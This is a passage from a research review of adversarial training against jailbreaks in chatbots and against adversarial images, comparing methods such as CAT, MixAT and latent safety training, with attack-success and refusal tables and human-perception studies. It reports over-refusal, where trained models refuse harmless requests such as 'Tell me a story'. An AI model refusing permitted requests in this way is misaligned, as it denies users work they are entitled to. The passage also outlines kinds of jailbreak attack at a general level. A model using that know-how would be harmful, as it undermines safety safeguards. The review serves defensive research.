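Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model shows that a falling upper bound doesn't guarantee a falling error. If the inputs have a single feature with variance 1, W equals 1, and there are very many examples, the trained model predicts the correct answer multiplied by 1/(1 + ε²). Its prediction is exactly right at ε = 0 and half the correct value at ε = 1.

Suppose an attack can move the prediction of the model trained at ε = 0 by 8% of the correct answer. It can move the prediction of the model trained at ε = 1 by only 4%, but that model is already off by 50%, so its total error is 54%. A stronger attack that causes a 200% error at ε = 0 causes a 150% error at ε = 1. A larger radius ε makes the model respond less to everything in its prompt, including the genuine examples, so it helps only against strong attacks. The O(1) constant in the bound is so large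 that the bound doesn't show the loss of ordinary accuracy.

The singular values also belong to the trained matrix, so they may change with ε. If they all double when ε doubles, the fraction stays the same.

The theorem shows that training on shifted embeddings can limit the effect of shifted inputs, even if no input produces those embeddings, which helps address whether training examples must be valid. But the theorem's model has no counterpart to a harmful request or a refusal, and its attacker makes slight numerical changes rather than changing whole words as a jailbreak does. A deployed chatbot also has many nonlinear layers, and the theorem can't be used to predict which jailbreaks the chatbot will resist or how large ε should be.

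#### Tests on six chatbots

The bound suggested a change to CAT, which Fu and Wang call ER-CAT. It adds a penalty for the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values around their mean:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They compared the two methods on six models, using 100 harmful requests and six attacks. Four attacks search for text to add to the request, and two rewrite the request or place it in a new setting. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks, calculated from their results. Usefulness is how often a judge model preferred the chatbot's answers to ordinary requests over an older model's. All values are percentages.

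| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

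CAT lowered the average attack success on all six models, which is good evidence that training on vectors that match no text can protect a model against real prompts. It also made every model less useful, with a drastic loss for Mistral-7B.

The evidence for the theory is weaker. Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 throughout, so they didn't test whether a larger radius helps. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that a larger radius made Gemma more robust but less useful, as we would expect from the simple model. ER-CAT improved the trade-off on four models but not on Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2B. The two methods also differed in the weight of the safety loss, which was 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone might explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect.

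### Adding real prompts

Averages across attacks can hide how easily an attacker succeeds by trying several methods. *MixAT* therefore counts a request as broken if at least one of seven kinds of attack, including the plain request, succeeds. This corresponds to union accuracy for images.

It proposes paraphrasing the harmful request in real, persuasive language and then shifting the paraphrase's embeddings. Half the training batches use paraphrases, and the rest use the plain request. The table compares this method with training on either kind of change alone. "Harmless requests answered" is measured on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive refusal. All values are percentages.

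| Model | Training | Requests broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| | Shifted embeddings (CAT) | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| | Real paraphrases | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| | Both (MixAT) | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| | Shifted embeddings (CAT) | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| | Real paraphrases | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| | Both (MixAT) | 25.0 | 40.0 |
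| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| | Shifted embeddings (CAT) | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| | Real paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| | Both (MixAT) | 7.5 | 47.2 |

Each kind of training protected mainly against its own kind of attack, so neither was enough alone. On Zephyr-7B, after CAT, a rewriting attack succeeded on 55% of requests and a search for added text on 12.5%. After training on paraphrases, the rewriting attack succeeded on 15% and the search on 55%. These tests also used only 40 requests, so each request changes a success rate by 2.5 points, but the advantage of combining the two kinds of training is far larger than that.

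Valid examples and shifted vectors thus each added protection that the other lacked. However, the paraphrases have to suit the current model. When the program generated all its adversarial examples in advance against the untrained Llama-3-8B, the share of broken requests rose from 25% to 52.5%. Adding some text found by search to the training reduced the share to 15%, but training then took about eight times as much computation.

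### Widening the range of altered vectors

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that CAT and latent training fall short because the harmful answers used in training vary too little. Latent training usually aims for one fixed answer per request, so the model keeps training against much the same behaviour. Real jailbreaks can draw out a harmful answer as role play, as computer code or in another language. The shortcomings could also mean that training needs real text.

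Their method needs no target answer. It learns 64 shifts in an early layer and measures how each one changes the activations in a later layer, averaged over several harmful requests. These average changes form the columns of a matrix C, and the method maximises the sum of C's singular values (the nuclear norm). For two columns of length 3, the sum is about 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are at right angles. The method therefore favours shifts whose effects are both large and different from one another.

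On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary latent training lowered the average harmfulness score from 49.9 to 6.9 out of 100 against attacks that search for text to add. For requests disguised as code, it lowered the score only from 23.3 to 19.9. The new method lowered the two scores to 1.3 and 6.3. In a further comparison, 64 shifts chosen to be as different as possible protected the model as well as 512 shifts did.

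These shifts still match no text, yet they greatly improved protection against a kind of real prompt that ordinary latent training had barely affected. This suggests that the narrow range of the training vectors was a bigger problem than their failure to match text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors reaches only activations near the original ones, which probably can't cover everything that real jailbreaks do.

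### Refusing harmless requests

In chatbot training, a perturbation could also change which response is correct. If it made the vectors of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one while the label remained "refuse", the model would learn to refuse harmless requests.

Reported refusal rates are consistent with this. The share of XSTest requests that models answered fell to about half with CAT, but stayed at 72% or more on all four models tested after training on paraphrases, whose labels a person could check. On OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that sound harmful, latent training raised the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B from 10.0% to 38.4% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 5.6% to 21.5%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, shifts larger than the best size increased refusals without improving robustness, as we would expect if larger shifts produced more wrong labels.

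Other results count against this explanation. R2D2 trains on the full harmful request with text added, so its labels should be correct, yet Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 answered only 33.6% of the XSTest requests, fewer than Zephyr-7B trained with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues found a simpler cause in both R2D2 and their own models. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the models had learned to refuse commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a harmful request that was phrased politely.

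Searching for vectors at which the model gives the harmful answer offers some protection against wrong labels, because refusal is presumably still the right response at any vector the search finds. A third method, ReFAT, comes closer to changing the label on purpose, since it shifts the activations of harmful requests toward the average for harmless ones. But in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, ReFAT caused fewer refusals on OR-Bench than ordinary latent training on all three models. On Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate was 29.9% with ReFAT and 38.4% with ordinary latent training.

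Training that concentrates on the hardest examples could make wrong labels more damaging. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average safety loss with one that gives high-loss examples more weight. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last can receive about 95% of the weight instead of 25%, depending on a setting that the program adjusts during training. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average attack success rate after CAT from 10.0% to 5.6%. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. The reweighting may not have caused this low answer rate, because *MixAT* reports the same 65% for ordinary CAT on that model.

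The measured compliance rate depends strongly on the choice of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful ones. On XSTest, the published version of their model answered 63.6%.

Chen and colleagues reduced refusals by also applying the shifts to harmless requests and training the model to answer those as it originally did. Their Llama-3-8B model refused 19.5% of OR-Bench prompts, about half the rate with ordinary latent training but still twice the original model's rate. Their training data included other prompts from the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Researchers could test whether wrong labels cause the refusals by training two models with the same requests and shifts, but applying the shifts to harmless requests in only one of them.

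## Studies with human observers

People can look at an altered photo and name what it shows, but they can't read a shifted embedding and say whether refusal is still the right response. People have named what they saw in the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues and the masked photos of Zimmerli and colleagues, but we can learn little from their answers about colour photos altered within the usual limits. Laidlaw and colleagues asked participants only whether they noticed a change. Other researchers have asked people to name the altered objects, or have compared people's answers with those of adversarially trained networks.

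### The same limit can keep or change the label

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people online for three experiments. Each experiment limited the change to an image using a different norm, either L0 (the number of altered pixels), L2 or L∞. One group of participants saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people. All participants chose one of ten labels and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Because each group saw only one version of an image, nobody could compare an altered image with its original.

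The networks were ones that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. To fool people, one of the researchers edited 75 digits by hand while watching the network's answer. For the photos, a program steered the attack with SSIM, a measure of how well two images match in brightness, contrast and local structure. The program kept SSIM high to hide the change and low to mislead people. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the original class.

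| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4–5% of pixels on average | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, L2 length of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, L∞ change of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The hand-edited digits differed from the originals in only about 35 of 784 pixels. Participants' average confidence in their answers was 4.2, close to the 4.5 for unaltered digits, so most of them apparently saw a clear new digit rather than a smudged version of the original. On the photos altered to fool people, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that participants were more often confused than convinced they saw a different object.

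In the last two columns, the photos were changed by the same amount, but people's accuracy differed by 32 points under L2 and 43 under L∞. So whether a copied label is correct depends on which perturbation the search finds, as well as on ε. Sharif and colleagues warn that the usual distances allow examples that mislead people, and that training on such examples could teach a network labels that people would not give. They don't claim that published adversarial examples mislead people.

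The changes to the photos were large. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual training limit. An L2 change of 6, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photo, changes each pixel value by about 28 steps. The researchers acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool people at all.

### How papers choose a distance

Researchers often call changes imperceptible without first checking their limits on people. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured changes with pixel distances such as L2 and L∞. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that these distances match human perception. Half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

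To test the assumption, the researchers showed people a photo of a panda, a macaw or a cat and let them strengthen a perturbation step by step until it became just noticeable. The ten kinds of perturbation ranged from changing a single colour value to changing the whole image, and included those of FGSM and PGD. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

If a distance d matched perception, the just-noticeable versions of a photo would all be equally far from the original. Write x₀ for the original and x_v for the just-noticeable version under perturbation v. The mismatch is then

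$$\kappa=\frac{\max_v d(x_v,x_0)}{\min_v d(x_v,x_0)}$$

A perfect distance would give a ratio of 1. Using median answers, Sen and colleagues found a ratio of about 14 for L∞ on all three photos, and between 90 and 143 for L2. A distance based on the last hidden layer of an image network gave 355 or more. This result doesn't test LPIPS, which combines several layers. Typical mismatches are probably smaller, because the ratio depends only on the two most extreme perturbations, and the perturbations included an odd case that changed one colour value out of 268,203.

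Two of their examples concern the usual limit of 8/255. Participants noticed the FGSM perturbation in the panda image once it reached 4/255. In the cat image, they didn't notice a recoloured box of 8 × 12 pixels until its values had changed by 35 steps, although the network classified the cat as a lynx from 20 steps onward. Training within 8/255 therefore includes some visible changes and excludes some invisible ones that fool the network.

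Sen and colleagues consider training on noticeable changes wasted effort because a person would catch the attack, but this holds only if a person is watching. Wu and colleagues found that training on visible rectangles protected against stickers far better than training on small changes did.

### Wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Most tests are built on the assumption that a change within 8/255 never alters a person's answer. RobustBench, for example, scores every answer on CIFAR-10 against the label of the unaltered photo. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, after asking why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset had stalled near 71% while accuracy on unaltered photos was close to 100%.

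#### What more computation would buy

They first considered whether the networks were simply too small or had too little data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic photos, with a limit of 8/255, and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. These constants apply to ideal synthetic photos that match the statistics of real ones exactly. With poorer photos, the last term is larger. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

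$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.26-0.75\,L$$

With 300 million weights and 300 million images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.48, which gives a predicted accuracy of 77%. Multiplying both numbers by 100 takes 10,000 times as much computation and raises the prediction to 85%. The 0.48 term stays the same however many weights and images are used, and accuracy levels off near 90%. The researchers estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

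The formulas also helped them train better networks. The previous leading network had too many weights for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher. Their best network had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, some more than once. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test photos correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 3 points above the previous record.

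#### What people saw in the misclassified photos

A limit of 90% could come from an error in the formula, from a weakness of adversarial training, or from altered test photos whose labels, copied from the originals, are wrong. To check the labels, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered test photos that the best network had misclassified. For each photo, they individually chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They later did the same with the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, classified the altered photos as well.

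On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered photos, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered ones. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered photo as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 photos were invalid by this rule, or 28% of the network's errors and 7% of the test set.

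For 39% of the invalid photos, or about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, faint changes had made a cat look like a bird, or a horse look like a dog. The other invalid photos no longer showed any clear object.

On the 280 photos, the network changed its answer in the same way as people did, and the benchmark counted the new answer as wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found the reverse error on digits, where networks kept the original answer although people had changed theirs.

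Leaving out the invalid photos raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated people's score on the full test, assuming that they would correctly name all 7,371 altered photos that the network got right. The estimate was 90.46%, which is close to the limit in the formula. Without the invalid photos, it was 96.46%.

The two figures near 90% may agree partly by coincidence. One is an extrapolation far beyond any network the researchers trained, while the other depends on three people who worked on the project and knew that the photos had been altered. These three also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, so some of the photos were already hard. The assumption about the other 7,371 photos may overestimate human accuracy, because an attack that fails to change the network's answer can still confuse a person. But the attack was designed to fool the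 network rather than people, which biases the comparison against the network.

The study is still good evidence that limiting perturbations to 8/255 doesn't guarantee a correct label on CIFAR-10. However, the share of wrong labels applies to attacks on this network. It would probably be much lower for attacks on an ordinary network, which produce perturbations that look like noise.

Training images need separate consideration because the search used in training is weaker than AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues show one image of a horse that looks like either a dog or a horse after the ten-step PGD search used in training. They didn't count how many training images had the same problem. If the perturbations become more meaningful as the network becomes more robust, as Addepalli and colleagues argue, wrong labels should be rare at the start of training and more common toward the end.

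### Changes made with robust networks

The same tendency can be useful if it means that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that people also use. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this by using networks to alter photos and asking people what they saw. The networks were one ordinary ResNet-50 and three trained adversarially with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. The photos were larger than CIFAR-10's, with 150,528 colour values each. An L2 change of 3, spread evenly, moves each value by about 2 steps out of 255, and a change of 30 moves each by about 20.

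Participants saw each photo for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal groups. Changes of length 30 made with the network adversarially trained on changes of length up to 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. Random noise and changes made with the ordinary network, both of the same length, had hardly any effect. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the change, and only the adversarially trained networks produced directions that affected people strongly.

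The researchers also perturbed images toward a target chosen in advance, for example to make a dog look like a crab. With perturbations of length 30, people named the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Mixing in an equal amount of a real photo of the target had no such effect.

Brief viewing doesn't seem to explain these results, because varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. In contrast, earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues used ordinary networks to alter photos, and the altered photos misled viewers only when they had little time to look.

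To compare people with networks fairly, Gaziv and colleagues tested a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, on the same altered photos. People typically needed changes about twice as large as this network did before their answers shifted equally often. Adversarial training had greatly narrowed the gap between networks and people but had not closed it.

The perturbations had a length of 30, ten times the training limit. The experiment shows that training at a limit of 30 would include many images whose correct label had changed, and that a robust network helps the search find them. It doesn't show that the network's own training images had wrong labels. Training on much smaller perturbations was enough to make the network's larger ones meaningful to people.

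The network trained with perturbations of size 3 was more like people than the one trained at size 1. The network trained at size 10 was about as similar to people as the one trained at size 3, but its perturbations of a given length disrupted people's answers less.

Robust networks can also make photos easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photos to raise a robust network's score for the correct class, and people then named 16 kinds of animal more accurately. The network's score on an unaltered photo also predicted how often people would get it right. The researchers used both findings to teach beginners to distinguish moth species, skin lesions and tissue samples, starting with easy photos and strongly enhanced ones. On new, unaltered images, these learners' accuracy above chance was 33–72% higher than a control group's. Part of the gain came from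 the order of the photos, but the result is hard to explain unless the network and people rely on some of the same features.

### Images that divide two robust networks

A network can share some features with people and still draw the line between classes in a different place. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images on which two robust networks confidently disagree and asked people which network was right. The networks came from a set of four leading ImageNet classifiers, all trained on L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

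For each image, the researchers assigned a different class to each of two networks, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. An evolutionary search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

$$-\log p_1(\text{lion}\mid x)-\log p_2(\text{race car}\mid x)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give for image x. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the sum is about 0.33. If both are 0.1, it is 4.6. The generator had learned from ImageNet photos, which kept the results object-like. In earlier work that searched pixel by pixel, images that divided two robust networks were often unrecognisable to people.

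The researchers made 1,008 images, covering all six pairs of networks and eight classes. Sixty participants judged 168 images each, so ten people judged each image. Participants chose between the two classes assigned to the image and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Comparison | Agreement on the class |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks with people, on images built to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
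| The same networks with people, on images built to divide two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks with people, on all the images | 60.7–73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| One participant with another | 81.3% |

#### Why the first row is close to 50%

The average in the first row has to be 50% because of how Reznik and colleagues built the images, so it isn't evidence that people were guessing. Two networks always disagree on an image made to divide them, and people can choose only between those two classes. Every human answer therefore matches exactly one of the networks. If people agree with one network 58% of the time, they agree with the other 42% of the time. The four networks appear equally often, so their average is 50% however closely they resemble people.

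The individual scores could still have differed. For example, one network could have matched people on 86% of its images, about as often as the majority of the other participants did. Its three rivals would then have matched people on 14% of the images they shared with it and 50% of the rest, or 38% overall. The researchers confirmed with simulated participants that a network with human-like preferences would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. No network had such a lead, and none of the six pairs differed significantly from an even split.

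Even on images where all ten people chose the same class, each network agreed with them only about half the time, so human uncertainty doesn't explain the result. All four networks make confident errors on images that people classify unanimously. The search looked for such images, so their frequency here can't be used to estimate how often the networks make these errors on ordinary photos.

On a more sensitive measure, which accounted for how strongly networks and people preferred a class, two of the four networks weakly matched people.

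#### The networks that the search didn't target

The 17 further networks give a fairer comparison, since nothing forced their average to be 50%. All of them agreed with people more often than chance, but on average 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

The gap might be smaller on other images, because these were chosen to make robust networks, rather than people, disagree. Such images are likely to be hard for other robust networks too. The researchers excluded networks derived from the original four, but the 17 were still robust ImageNet classifiers and could share some of the same weaknesses.

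The study also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had made the classifiers more or less like people. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on digits and CIFAR-10 images by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training may therefore make a network more like people but still leave large differences.

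#### How both results can hold

If a slider gradually turns a frog into a dog, one network might change its answer at 30 on a scale of 100, a person at 50 and a second network at 70. Moving the slider past 70 changes all three answers, which is the kind of effect Gaziv and colleagues measured. The networks disagree about the images at 40 and 60, and the person agrees with the second network at 40 and the first at 60. Reznik and colleagues searched for images like these.

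The slider understates the disagreement. People should be unsure near their own decision boundary, but the four networks matched participants only 48.0–52.6% of the time even on answers that participants marked as certain. Some of the networks' boundaries must therefore lie well away from people's.

These disagreements also don't mean that the training failed. The networks were trained to give stable answers within 4/255 of real photos, and the generated images didn't have to lie within that distance of any photo. Even if the labels were correct throughout the perturbation set, that alone would not determine the networks' answers outside it.

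### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, go farther from real photos and ask how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to one class. They start from random noise, adjust the pixels until the network gives the class a probability above 90%, and repeat this many times. They then measure how many dimensions the resulting images fill. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

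$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the images in one direction. If three directions have equal variance and the others have none, d is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, d is 2.

For an ordinary network with no robust accuracy at 8/255, a class filled about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, while real photos of the class filled about 10, or about 20 by another measure. In CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, a meaningful caption filled nearly the same number of dimensions as a string of random letters.

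They propose that this explains adversarial examples, because if the images that a network classifies as "cat" spread through almost the whole space, some of them will be close to any photo of a dog. They report that among 18 networks, those whose classes filled fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy. Even in the most robust networks, the classes filled far more dimensions than real photos do, and only the few lowest-dimensional classes showed signs of matching human perception.

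The comparison with people is indirect because the human figure comes from real photos, not from every image that a person would confidently call a cat. A cat photo with a little noise in any direction still shows a cat, so by the definition used for networks, the human class would also extend in all 3,072 dimensions. The starting noise may also inflate the networks' participation ratio. A slight change to the noise is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, so the final images keep nearly all the variety of the noise. A robust network requires a larger change, which could lower the measured dimension and account for part of the correlation.

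Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances in a simplified model, where each class is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random image to the class falls from about 500 to 50 as the class grows from a few dimensions to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, but an L∞ change of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.7. The model therefore gives the right trend but doesn't explain how close real adversarial examples are.

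Despite these doubts, ordinary networks do confidently classify images that look like noise to people, and their training does little to prevent this. Adversarial training usually starts from real photos and searches only among images close to them, so it doesn't directly correct those classifications, however faithful its perturbations are to human perception.

### The comparison still missing

None of these studies varied how many of the training perturbations kept the label a person would give. Gaziv and colleagues changed the size of the perturbations, and Bartoldson and colleagues changed the network and the data. Reznik and colleagues trained their four main networks with the same limit on perturbation size. Varying that limit can't isolate the effect of the labels, because it also changes coverage and the difficulty of training.

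Addepalli and colleagues came closer to testing whether faithful labels make a network classify images more as people do. They added an LPIPS penalty and softened the copied labels, but they measured accuracy under attack, not agreement with people. A direct test would train two networks with the same data, perturbation limit and search method, and remove or relabel the misleading training images for only one of them. If faithful labels have this effect, that network should agree with people more often on images like those of Reznik and colleagues.

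Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images during training. This would require a more accurate automatic judge than GPT-4 was in their study. GPT-4 gave the original label to 1,160 of the 2,629 images, although 1,902 counted as valid, so a filter based on its answers would have removed at least 742 valid images. A newer model might remove fewer, but researchers would first have to compare its answers with people's.
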